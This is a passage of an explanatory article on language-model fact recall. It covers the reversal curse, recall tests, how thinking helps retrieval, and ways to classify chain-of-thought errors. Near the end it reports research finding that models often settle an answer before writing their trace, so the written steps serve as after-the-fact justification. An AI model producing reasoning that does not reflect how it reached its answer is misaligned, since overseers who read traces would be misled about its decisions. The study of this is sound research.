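| Encoding | 2 | The article's text up to the word before "Bobby Paterson", for the model to continue |
| Forward recall | 2 | Who was the bassist that formed Love and Money? |
| Reverse recall | 2 | Which band did Bobby Paterson form with three members of Friends Again? |
| Recognition | 4 | The four recall questions with four options each |

The second encoding test gives the model the same text, typically about 100 words long, but ends with a question instead of an unfinished sentence, because a chat model may continue the sentence in some other sensible way.

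Calderon and colleagues used Google Search to find and discard questions with several right answers. Some reverse questions needed extra details to have only one. Many films premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so the question about *There's Still Tomorrow* also names its director, Paola Cortellesi. This makes grading fairer, but a model that remembers Cortellesi's film can answer without knowing anything about the festival, so some of the reverse scores may be too high.

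Each model answered every question eight times. With $c$ correct and $i$ incorrect answers, its grade on a question is

$$g = \frac{c}{c + i},$$

and it passes if $g > 0.5$. In the paper's terms, a model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding tests, and knows the fact if it passes all four recall questions. The researchers tested recall with and without thinking, meaning a chain of thought before the answer. They then gave each fact one of five profiles:

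- Encoding failure: the model neither encodes the fact nor knows it.
- Recall failure: it encodes the fact but does not know it, even with thinking.
- Recall with thinking: it encodes the fact but knows it only when it thinks first.
- Direct recall: it encodes the fact and knows it without thinking.
- Inference without encoding: it fails the encoding tests but knows the fact with thinking, perhaps by working it out from other facts.

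### How much the models recall

The table gives the percentage of facts with each of the first four profiles. Inference without encoding accounted for 1% or less in all these models.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 |
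| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. When answering without thinking, both models failed to recall some facts they had encoded, amounting to 26% of the facts for Gemini 3 Pro and 34% for GPT-5. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall, rather than storage, is now the main obstacle for the strongest models.

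The size of this gap depends partly on the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tests with the help of a paragraph of text, but it counts as known only if the model passes all four of the other tests. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each of the six tests would be counted as encoding 99% of the facts and knowing only 66%, even though recall was no harder for it than completing the article. Someone who asks a single question will also see fewer failures than the table suggests. GPT-5 passed both forward questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded.

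A fact can count as "encoded" even if the model stored it in a way that prevents recall. Allen-Zhu and Li's models trained on one biography per person would have passed this kind of encoding test, although they couldn't answer questions. Some recall failures on WikiProfile may also come from how the model stored the fact. The clearest retrieval failures involve facts that a model recalls only with thinking, since the model evidently could reach them.

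Calderon and colleagues also argue that making a model larger improves storage more than recall. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. But only an encoded fact can count as a recall failure, and the smallest model had encoded few facts. The share of encoded facts that the models recalled directly rose from about 6% to 47%, so size seems to help with both storage and recall.

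The gap between storing a fact and recalling it is larger for rare facts than for popular ones. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded, but only 63.3% of the rare ones it had encoded.

### Reverse questions with options

GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked forward questions and 74% when asked reverse questions. Twelve of the 13 models did worse in reverse. The drop is small compared with the near-total failure in the celebrity experiment, but Calderon and colleagues could not control the training text. They call a question "reverse" based on the order of information in one Wikipedia article, and other pages may well name Paterson before Love and Money. Many of GPT-5's correct reverse answers may therefore come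 from ordinary forward recall of other text.

With multiple choice, reverse questions were no longer harder than forward ones. They were easier for nine of the models and about equally hard for the other four. This was also true when the researchers included facts that the models had not encoded, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places.

Calderon and colleagues infer that the models store the association in both directions, because the models recognize the right answer when they see it. In a summary of the work from August 2026, the researchers state flatly that the reversal curse is a recall problem.

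The multiple-choice result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the options put the source in the prompt. A model that sees "Love and Money" among the options can recall that Paterson formed that band and choose it. This requires only the forward link, from band to founder, and the model can check the other three bands in the same way. Reverse questions would then be about as easy as forward ones even if the weights held no link from Paterson to the band.

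Llama-2 13B was trained on sentences about invented celebrities that put the name first. Given a description, it usually picked the right name from four options but could rarely produce the name without them. The options probably helped because they gave it names from which to recall the descriptions. Its success with them is therefore poor evidence that it learned a link from description to name.

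The encoding tests don't settle the matter either, because they run only in the forward direction. The researchers wrote no reverse version, since the article's text would often have given away the answer. A model can therefore count as encoding the fact about Love and Money even if it has no way to get from Paterson to the band. This is a realistic possibility, because Coda-Forno and colleagues found signs that models store the two directions separately.

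Some options are also easy to eliminate. In the example Calderon and colleagues give, the reverse question asks which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and Friends Again is one of the four options.

### Recognition without reversal

Models can be better at recognizing a fact than recalling it, even when the question follows the order of the training text. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The sample training sentences name the disease first and the recall question asks for the cure, so this is forward recall. All the models learned to confirm that Hoibalbali was the cure before they could name it. When the researchers then trained them on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while recognition declined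 more slowly.

Recognition tests can also overstate what a model knows. When Davidson and colleagues retrained the models on new answers to the same questions, the models stopped producing the old answers. But when asked to verify answers, they often confirmed both the old and the new. A model's "yes" may therefore mean only that it has seen two things together at some point.

The newest models in the WikiProfile study were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, but Davidson and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4. When they asked it for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time. When they instead gave it scores to check, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones.

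Further training can cause a similar gap. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning on a specialist subject, a model's score on open trivia questions fell from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady or rose slightly. The multiple-choice tests used different questions, so the comparison is rough.

Whether reversal failures are failures of logic doesn't depend much on who is right, because the model is missing the fact when it answers whether it lacks the reverse link or can't activate it. The difference matters for repairs, because a better prompt might activate an existing link, but if there is none, the model needs new training text or a forward route to the answer.

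### An experiment to decide it

One way to test for a reverse link is to stop showing the options and measure how probable each one is as an answer. The model then can't start from the band's name, because nothing in the prompt mentions it. Berglund and colleagues' likelihood test did this for the invented celebrities and found no link. On real facts, the test has to allow for famous bands being likelier answers to any question about bands. Pairing the questions would take care of this. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be reverse questions about two similar bands, and let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the first tokens of their correct answers. The quantity to measure is

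$$D = \log \frac{P(a_1 \mid q_1)}{P(a_1 \mid q_2)} + \log \frac{P(a_2 \mid q_2)}{P(a_2 \mid q_1)}.$$

A band's general fame raises the numerator and denominator of its fraction equally, so it cancels out. The experiment should use only questions that the model gets right with options and wrong without them. $D$ should be above zero on average if the weights link Paterson to his band, but close to zero if the model can only check options forwards. The two bands would need to be very similar, because otherwise a Scottish-sounding surname could favour the right one.

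Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) paired questions in a similar way in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, but they measured how confidently a model continues once it has the first token, and they did not separate forward questions from reverse ones.

A second experiment would change the forward fact by editing a model to name a different bassist for Love and Money, then repeat the multiple-choice question about Paterson. If the model had been checking the options forwards, it should stop choosing Love and Money, but if it had been using a separate reverse link, it should still choose that band. Guo and colleagues made forward edits that left reverse naming unchanged, as this experiment requires, but somewhat improved reverse judgments, which hints that models make such judgments by going forwards. The Gemma 3 models would suit both experiments because their weights are public and they already have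 WikiProfile results.

### Why thinking helps

In the models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Each WikiProfile question asks for a single fact and requires no inference, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mostly helps models find what they have stored. Prompting the Gemma models to think made them less consistent, which suggests that the benefit may depend on training.

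Gekhman and colleagues investigated how thinking helps models answer factual questions, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose thinking can be turned on or off. They used two sets of 1,000 questions, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions. If thinking helped by breaking questions into steps, it should have helped most on complex questions. They found no sign of this, but they had too few complex questions to rule it out.

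Thinking helps partly by giving the model more computation to find the answer with, since it does only a limited amount for each token it writes. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by replacing the model's trace with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 0.206 without thinking to 0.262 on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 0.457 to 0.554 on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the gain did not come just from switching to thinking mode. Too much filler reduced the benefit, which on SimpleQA-Verified declined beyond about 2,000 tokens.

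In one example, the model wrongly gave 2019 as the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. With thinking on, it correctly answered 2018, although its trace only restated the question and planned a web search it could not run. The filler worked just as well as the trace. Allen-Zhu and Li had found no noticeable benefit from padding, but their small models had not been trained to write long traces.

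The model's real traces gave accuracies of 0.279 and 0.569 on nearly the same questions, so filler provided most of the gain when the model had only one try. When Gekhman and colleagues counted a question as answered if any of up to 100 tries was right, filler did worse than the real traces, so the content of a trace evidently matters too.

To isolate the effect of a trace's content, the researchers extracted the facts the model had recalled in it and removed any that restated the question or gave the answer. Giving the model a list of the remaining facts helped more than filler of the same length, even with thinking off. On EntityQuestions, the list worked as well as the full trace. In one example of this effect, called factual priming, the model correctly named the tenth king of Nepal when the earlier kings were in its context, but named the seventh when given filler.

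The recalled facts can be false. Gekhman and colleagues had a model with web search check each one, then compared traces whose facts were all correct with traces that contained at least one false fact:

| Questions | Right answers, all facts correct | Right answers, a false fact |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Traces with false facts led to wrong answers more often, even when the researchers compared traces for the same question. Across different questions, the difference would be exaggerated because hard questions probably produce more false facts and more wrong answers. The researchers didn't insert the false facts, so some other weakness in a trace could have caused both the false fact and the wrong answer. Keeping only traces whose facts were all correct raised accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%.

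Davidson and colleagues found that raising the level of reasoning effort made little difference to how often GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models recalled the right answer. Some of their questions asked for lottery numbers or closing share prices, and it is hard to see what related fact would help a model recall a lottery number.

### From a reverse question to forward ones

Thinking reduced GPT-5's gap between forward and reverse questions from 9 points to 2. Gekhman and colleagues observe that models often list candidate answers in their traces, which may explain the smaller gap. Asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a model could list several Manchester bands and recall where each played its first gig. For Oasis, it would recall the Boardwalk. The model would then be answering several forward questions instead of one reverse question, as it can with multiple-choice options,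 but it would have to generate the options itself.

This is an inference from the two studies, neither of which tested it. It fits one result from Gekhman and colleagues, who found that the list of facts became less useful when they removed every fact that mentioned the right answer, even in passing. But having the right name in the list could help for other reasons, for instance by making the model more likely to repeat it.

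The smaller gap is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a process that recovered the same share of misses in both directions would have shrunk it nearly as much. Without thinking, GPT-5 missed 17.1% of the facts on forward questions and 26% on reverse ones. Thinking raised recall by 12 and 19 points respectively, recovering about 70% of the forward misses and 73% of the reverse ones.

A fairer test would put a bare list of candidates, including the right one, in the trace and compare its effect with that of filler of the same length. If models convert reverse questions into forward ones, the list should help more with reverse questions than with forward ones, even after accounting for the lower baseline accuracy on reverse questions.

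### The comparison with human memory

People also recall some things better in one direction. The alphabet, for example, is harder to recite backwards, but it is a long sequence, and people can usually still do it slowly. A person who had read 30 sentences about Daphne Barrington and her film would probably name her when asked who directed it. The fine-tuned GPT-3 almost never reversed such facts.

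A closer parallel is the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a speaker can't produce a word they know but can often give its meaning or first letter. Sok and colleagues note that hearing the word's first sound often lets the speaker recall it. They tried the equivalent with 16 open models by supplying the first token of the right answer. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model, on English questions with answers of at least two tokens. A random first token made the models less accurate.

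The first token is also a clue. Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" may guess Paris without ever having known it. Sok and colleagues therefore gave four models either the right first token or one that began a different answer of the same type, choosing pairs of tokens that the model had considered about equally likely. Both tokens made the models change their answers, but they continued more confidently after the right one in 60–67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The effect is modest, but the models seem to have had some information about the answer that they failed to use.

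The likeness is weaker when it comes to recognizing what is in memory. A person with a word on the tip of their tongue feels that they know it, and usually rejects the wrong words that come to mind. A model that answers "the Stone Roses" may give no sign that it has stored the right band. Its uncertainty about the first token helps predict whether the answer is wrong, but not necessarily whether the right one is in its weights. Sok and colleagues had Llama-3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters, but this helped little because the model usually continued its own wrong answer more confidently than the right one.

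Calderon and colleagues compare their multiple-choice results with the feeling of knowing, which is people's sense that they would recognize an answer they can't recall. People make this prediction before they see any options, whereas WikiProfile measures whether models recognize the answer when they see it. To look for a feeling of knowing, a researcher would have to ask the model beforehand whether it expects to recognize the answer, then compare its predictions with its choices. If the predictions were accurate, a model could save its thinking for facts that it has stored but can't recall directly.

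## Telling a recall failure from a bad inference in a chain of thought

To find out from a trace why a model went wrong, a reader has to decide which sentences the model recalled and which it inferred. The wording rarely helps, because models write both in the same confident prose. Recall gaps leave some recognizable patterns, but these patterns are easy to misread.

### How a recall gap looks

Sometimes the model states a false fact and reasons correctly from it. A reader who sees only the wrong answer will blame the reasoning. A careful reading will reveal the false statement, but the reader may then suppose that the model never learned the true one. That would be a mistake in the Pendleton trace, where the model had stored the right composer but could not recall him from the names it was given.

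A model may also treat its failure to recall a fact as evidence that the fact is false. Asked about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, it might write that no such person is known and conclude that she has no famous son. People often reason this way, and it works when the fact would probably have come to mind if it were true. Suppose a model never names a famous son when there is none, and fails to recall one with probability $m$ when there is. By Bayes' rule, a failure to recall then multiplies the odds against a famous son by $1/m$. In 2023, GPT-4 failed on 21% of the forward questions, which asked for celebrities' parents, so a failure at that rate would multiply the odds by about 4.8. On the reverse questions, it failed for 67% of the pairs it had answered correctly in the forward direction, which gives a factor of only 1.5. The error is therefore in the unstated premise that the model would have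 recalled a famous son, which is false for reverse questions, rather than in excessive caution or the form of the argument from ignorance.

Gekhman and colleagues found that traces on simple factual questions rarely contain a derivation and tend to list candidates, mention related facts or describe a search. This text helps the model recall the fact, even though it looks unplanned. An auditor who labeled it overthinking, a *ReasoningLens* category that includes over-elaborating simple tasks, might recommend shorter traces and so remove the text that aids recall. The loss would be greatest for obscure facts, since Calderon and colleagues found that thinking raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 points and of popular ones by 11.3.

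Reasoning habits that work for maths may not work for recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that telling the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B to think step by step slightly improved its recall on two sets of trivia questions, by 1.1 and 1.3 points. The same instruction did not help with maths problems, where three models became less accurate.

Finally, a model may contradict itself, for instance by naming Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother in one place and writing elsewhere that nobody knows who her son is. *MMErroR* and *ReasoningLens* class internal contradictions as errors of reasoning or logic. That diagnosis is fair if both statements appear in the same trace, because the first was in the model's context when it wrote the second, and it missed a conclusion that followed. The diagnosis is wrong if the statements come from separate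 conversations, because the model may have looked up two entries from different cues.

### Excusing bad logic as missing knowledge

A reader who has heard of the reversal curse can mistake a bad inference for a recall failure. Suppose a model correctly states in its chain of thought that Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise, born in 1962, then calculates that he is 54 in 2026. Models' failure to name Pfeiffer's son is a famous example of a recall gap, but this model recalled everything it needed and got the subtraction wrong.

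Errors on altered versions of familiar puzzles are harder to classify. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) changed a number or a condition in 25 well-known logic puzzles to make 149 variants with different answers. Eleven models from 2024 and 2025 were nearly perfect on the originals and much worse on the variants, often because they reproduced the well-known solution to the original. Even if the models had never seen the variants, each puzzle states everything a solver needs, so no fact was missing. The models recalled a solution that did not apply and failed to check it against the premises, which is an inference failure.

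### A constructed example

The following trace is a constructed example, not the output of any model. The question is "Is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son over sixty?"

1. Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Kevin Pfeiffer, who was born in 1971.
2. Someone born in 1971 is at most 55 years old in 2026.
3. Fifty-five is less than sixty, so the answer is no.

The right answer is yes, because Tom Cruise was born in July 1962. "Kevin Pfeiffer" is an invented name. Steps 2 and 3 follow from step 1, so the trace looks like a recall failure, but that isn't enough to show that it is one. A real test should use a less famous family.

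Each check below needs a new conversation, with web search off and today's date in the prompt. Cruise turned 60 in July 2022. Without the date, a model might calculate his age as of 2021 and correctly get a number under 60, which a reader might mistake for an arithmetic error.

1. Ask the forward question, "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" The original question also depends on his age, so ask when he was born as well. If the model answers both, its weights encode both facts. If it can't name his mother, it may never have stored the fact, and the other checks can show only whether it could have used it.
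2. Put the forward fact in the prompt: "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer." Then ask the original question. This is the control from the invented-celebrity experiments, with more work to do afterwards, since the model must also recall a birth year and compare two ages. If it fails, add the birth year and try again. A model that still fails has failed at inference.
3. Offer candidates. Ask which of four equally famous men, none of them called Pfeiffer, is her son. Repeat the question with different wrong options, since four correct choices in a row would happen by luck only about once in 256 attempts. Success shows that the model recognizes the answer, though it may do so by working forwards from Cruise's name.
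4. Resample. Ask the original question 20 times and note which son each trace names, as well as the final answer. A different invented son each time suggests guessing. If Cruise appears in a few traces, the model can sometimes reach the fact.
5. Correct the premise. Replace step 1 with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise, who was born in 1962" and let the model continue. Where a service does not allow users to edit a trace, paste the corrected step into the prompt. If the model now works out that he is 64 and answers yes, its later steps were sound. If it makes him 54, the false premise was hiding an inference failure.

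Resampling gives misleading results if the tester counts only the answers, because a model that invents a son born in 1950 would still correctly answer "yes". Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call this fortuitous correctness, and found it in fewer than 6% of the steps they examined. On a yes-or-no question, it could easily account for half of the answers.

The second and fifth checks look alike but test different things. With the forward fact in the prompt, the model still has to turn "Tom Cruise's mother" into "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son". The corrected premise already states the fact in reversed form. If a model succeeds with the corrected premise but fails with the forward fact, it has trouble with the reversal itself, even in context, which would count against the recall explanation.

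| Forward question | Fact in prompt | Candidates | Resampled traces | Premise corrected | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Various wrong sons | Right | Recall gap |
| Right | Right | Right | Cruise in some | Right | Unreliable recall |
| Wrong | Right | Near chance | Various wrong sons | Right | Fact probably not stored |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Various wrong sons | Right | Failure to reverse the fact in context |
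| Right | Wrong | Right | Cruise, then a bad step | Wrong | Inference failure |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The same wrong son | Right | Ambiguous |

In the ambiguous row, the model may have learned a false fact about Pfeiffer that competes with the true one, or it may have a default guess. Asking "Who is Kevin Pfeiffer's mother?" would help distinguish these cases, since a model that had learned the false fact should often name her.

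Other results are also ambiguous. A model can fail the forward question and still name Cruise in an occasional trace, which suggests that it stored the fact under some cue the tester did not try, perhaps in another language. If a model answers "No" without writing any reasoning, the tester has no premise to correct. The best substitute is to calculate, over many questions, how many errors would remain if recall were the only problem, as with the even and odd birth months. The tester also cannot use these checks to distinguish a missing reverse link from a dormant one, because both give the results in the first row.

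### Where published schemes draw the line

Most schemes for labelling errors in traces separate knowledge errors from reasoning errors, but they draw the boundary in different places. Under the scheme in *MMErroR*, the same recall failure can lead to either label. A model that can't recall someone's son has made a knowledge error if it invents one, but a reasoning error if it jumps to a conclusion without filling the gap, because a premise is missing.

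Mukhopadhyay and colleagues judge the premise and the conclusion of each step separately, which comes closer to what a diagnosis requires. They call a wrong conclusion from a true premise a "deductive failure" and a wrong conclusion from a false premise a "compounded failure". Steps 2 and 3 of the constructed trace would be compounded failures even though their logic is valid. A finer set of labels separates conclusions that are wrong only because of their premises from real fallacies. Deductive and compounded failures together made up roughly 25–35% of the steps written by five open models, but this headline figure includes both kinds of error, so it doesn't measure how often the logic was bad.

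*CMQCIC-Bench* (2025), a Chinese test of calculating medical quality indicators, deals with this by counting only the earliest error in each answer, because a wrong clinical fact spoils the reasoning that follows. This rule is sensible for the constructed trace, but it would hide a later subtraction error that only correcting the premise would reveal.

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest scheme. Human annotators sorted the errors in 1,236 long traces from early reasoning models into 23 types. In physics, chemistry and biology, knowledge errors and reasoning errors each made up 17.3% of errors, while on general reasoning problems, reasoning errors made up 43%. The most common type in the sciences was "understanding error", at 20.4%. A model that misunderstands a scientific concept might lack knowledge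 of it or misapply what it knows, so about a fifth of the science errors could be either recall failures or bad inferences.

### How reliably people and models apply the labels

Two raters can agree often by luck alone, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often the raters agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

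Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, tried to measure a reasoning failure in which a model notices a necessary detail of a maths problem and then drops or misuses it. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, examined 2,316 answers from 12 models in 11 languages, and native speakers rated a sample of 179. The native speakers agreed with the judge almost perfectly on whether an answer was right ($\kappa = 0.932$), but only slightly more often than chance on whether a wrong answer showed this failure (50.7% agreement, with 45.7% expected by chance; $\kappa = 0.093$).

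People could apply the category fairly consistently, and a second group of native speakers agreed with the first at $\kappa = 0.659$. Most of the judge model's disagreement with the second group came from its prompt. When Beesetty gave the same model the instructions written for people, with a narrower definition and an example, its agreement with that group rose from 0.147 to 0.636.

Half of the wrong answers also showed signs of more than one type of failure, so the share of failures attributed to dropped details ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%, depending on which type the program tested for first. A published percentage of "reasoning errors" may therefore depend as much on the sorting procedure as on the model.

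Part of the disagreement came from a missing premise. In the English version of a problem, Ibrahim has 702 puppies with spots, and 89% of all the puppies are spotted. The Bengali and Chinese translations left out "with spots", and models that read them sensibly answered 11%. The judge model had the same incomplete text, along with the answer of 89%, and attributed the error to a dropped detail in 27 of 32 cases. The two groups of native speakers did so in 4 and 8 cases. One of them pointed out, unprompted, that the spots were missing from the text. The models had reasoned correctly from the text they had, but the judge misclassified the missing premise as a failure to use it.

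Other studies report better agreement, though on different tasks. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), a model and two people checked saved runs of AI agents against 17 error codes. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had people and GPT-5 label the function of each passage in a maths trace, choosing from eight options that included recall and deduction.

| Study | What the raters judged | Raters | Agreement |
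|---|---|---|---|
| Beesetty | Whether a model dropped a detail | Two people | κ 0.659 |
| *MMErroR* | Four error types | Experts | κ 0.796 |
| *AlphaDiana* | 17 error codes | A model and people | 88.0%, κ 0.538 |
| *CMQCIC-Bench* | Clinical fact, rule or other error | People checking a model's labels | 87% |
| Mukhopadhyay and colleagues | Premise and conclusion of each step | GPT-4o and people | 71% |
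| Jeong and colleagues | Eight kinds of step | Three people per passage | κ 0.666 |
| Jeong and colleagues | Eight kinds of step | GPT-5 and the majority of people | 76.2%, κ 0.715 |

The higher figures should be discounted somewhat. The 88.0% in *AlphaDiana*, combined with its $\kappa$, implies that chance agreement was about 74%, presumably because most codes don't apply to most runs. The 87% comes from people reviewing labels that a model had already assigned, and agreement is easier to reach that way than when people label blind. *MMErroR* started with 10,000 traces, and its experts discarded any whose error might fit more than one type, so their $\kappa$ of 0.796 describes clear cases. Of the 10,000 traces, 3,929 passed the first round of checks and 1,997 made it into the benchmark.

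Models often get even the clear cases wrong. The best model on *MMErroR*, Gemini 3 Pro, picked the right error type 66.65% of the time, compared with 76–90% for human experts and about 23% for random guessing. In *ReasoningLens*, models searched 130 long traces for errors that GPT-5.4 had inserted. They were graded by F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were correct. The best model overall, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 98.5 on unsafe content but only 65.1 on knowledge errors and 60.3 on logical errors. It found fewer than half of the logical errors. These scores are higher than the 40.8 that He and colleagues reported in early 2025 for the best model at finding faulty sections, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

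Inserted errors are probably easier to classify than natural ones. When a researcher tells GPT-5.4 to add a knowledge error, the researcher knows why the resulting sentence is false. In a natural trace, the same false sentence could appear because the model never stored the fact, could not retrieve it, or had already settled on an answer.

Checking whether a statement is true is much easier than working out why a model wrote it. Gekhman and colleagues used a fact-checking model whose definite verdicts were close to 100% accurate in a small sample that people reviewed. It therefore makes sense to check each factual claim first, then whether each conclusion follows from the claims as written, and only then use the five checks to look for the cause of an error.

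### Measuring knowledge and reasoning separately in medicine

Medical questions require both broad factual knowledge and inference, so several groups have used them to measure the two separately. One approach is to sort the questions by which of the two they mainly test. *Disentangling Reasoning and Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) used a set in which experts had labelled 1,861 questions as mainly reasoning and 589 as mainly knowledge, and trained a classifier to sort others. The paper acknowledges that the task is inherently subjective. The labels also describe questions rather than errors, so a model can fail a question labelled as reasoning because it lacks one fact.

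*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) scores the steps of a trace. A "knowledge index" gives the share of steps that agree with medical textbooks. For reasoning, the researchers measured how surprising the correct answer was to another model after each step, using a quantity called perplexity, and averaged the reductions:

$$\Delta I = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\left(\mathrm{PPL}_{i-1} - \mathrm{PPL}_i\right).$$

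Here $\mathrm{PPL}_i$ is the perplexity of the correct answer after step $i$, and $t$ is the number of steps. On four of five medical benchmarks, the knowledge index tracked accuracy more closely than this measure did. The researchers conclude that most of the benchmarks depend more on knowledge than on reasoning.

The reasoning measure is weaker than it looks. The terms in the sum cancel in pairs, leaving

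$$\Delta I = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}_0 - \mathrm{PPL}_t}{t}.$$

The average therefore depends only on where the trace starts, where it ends and how many steps it has. A long trace scores lower than a short one that achieves the same thing. Fine-tuned models wrote more redundant steps, which may explain much of the 38.9% drop the researchers found after fine-tuning. The measure also does not isolate logic. In the constructed trace, the invented son would make the correct answer less expected, so a recall failure would lower the reasoning score.

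*The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) paired each reasoning task with a test of the knowledge behind it. In one task, a patient with severe kidney disease takes a full dose of the diabetes drug metformin, and the model must judge the claim that the treatment will help her and protect her kidneys. The knowledge test states that this dose is dangerous for such a patient and asks whether that is true. Six models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 91.8% on the knowledge tests and 25% on the tasks. Their wrong answers were also consistent, with 87% of repeated answers agreeing on average. Jullien and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but can't use it in reasoning.

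That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The knowledge test shows the model the fact, so it measures recognition. A model that agrees the dose is dangerous may still not recall the danger when the question doesn't mention it. Consistency doesn't rule this out, because a model that lacks a fact can give the same default answer every time. A better comparison would add the warning to the patient's description and repeat the original question. Some of the low scores may also come from the answer key. When a claim that a drug works is based on a trial without a control group, the template gives "contradiction" as the right label, but the paper's discussion treats "neutral" as correct.

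In *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2025), eleven doctors helped review 75 answers with their reasoning and reached a different conclusion. The study identifies limited medical knowledge as the main bottleneck. It attributes the most noticeable inconsistencies to trouble integrating relevant clinical information, which it distinguishes from flawed reasoning. Jullien and colleagues would call much the same trouble a reasoning failure, so the disagreement is partly about whether integration counts as reasoning. Under the definitions used here, overlooking a detail given in the question is an inference failure, because the model didn't need to recall it.

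Recall failures are also hard to spot when they appear as omissions. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) reports that about 90% of the reasoning steps of leading models agree with established medical knowledge, but that their reasoning is typically only 70–80% complete. A fact-checker can find every sentence in such a trace true and not notice that it lacks a fact the model failed to recall.

Testing which errors an intervention reduces may separate recall failures from bad inferences better than labeling the errors does. In *CMQCIC-Bench*, structured prompting made models considerably better at applying rules but did not reduce their errors about clinical facts. If both kinds of error had the same cause, the prompting should have reduced both.

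### Correct steps, wrong answer

Some wrong answers follow a chain of thought whose premises and steps are all correct. Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *CORRECT CHAINS, WRONG ANSWERS*, found such cases with their Novel Operator Test, which defines a logical operator in the prompt, often under an invented name. For example, "ZENT" is the ordinary "exclusive or" renamed, and is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The model then evaluates a chain such as ((A ZENT B) ZENT C) ZENT D. The prompt contains the definition and all the values, so the model doesn't have to recall any facts about the operator.

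Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, got 31 of 450 problems wrong when each problem chained seven operations. In all 31, every written step was correct but the final answer was wrong. In a separate run with 34 errors, a program confirmed that the last step of each trace gave "True" before the model answered "False".

Rao and colleagues showed the 31 traces to Claude in new conversations and asked what value the last step had computed. Claude answered correctly for all 31, and GPT-4o for 30. Prompting Claude to name the relevant row of the operator's definition at every step cut its errors from 34 in 300 to none, so it evidently could do the logic. When the researchers reran the 31 original problems with the randomness turned off, the mismatch recurred in 46%, so resampling would have shown that about half of the errors were unstable.

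This is still an inference failure, but a very small one, made when the model only had to repeat its own result. A reader who graded only the answers would probably conclude that Claude struggles with unfamiliar logic. The obvious remedy would be more practice with the operators, but that wouldn't address the step where the error occurred.

GPT-4o also failed in a simpler way on the same test. On chains with two operations, it answered the "exclusive or" problems in a single token and got 62% right. On chains with three, it usually wrote out its steps and got 92% right on the same operator, even though the problems were longer. Lack of knowledge can't explain the lower score either.

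### When the answer comes before the trace

All of this assumes that the trace contains the step that decided the answer, but it may not, and this problem seems to be worst for recall. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from their internal activity while they were still writing. The probes could predict the answer long before a second model could by reading the text. The gap was especially large on easy questions that mostly require recall, and smaller on hard ones with several steps. Stopping the model once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on the easier questions, with similar accuracy.

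If that happened in the constructed example, the model would have reached "no" before it wrote about Kevin Pfeiffer, and step 1 would be a justification of that answer. In the fifth check, a model that still answers "no" after the tester corrects the premise may therefore have reasoned badly, or it may be repeating an answer it had already reached. The second check avoids this problem by supplying the fact before the model starts to write.

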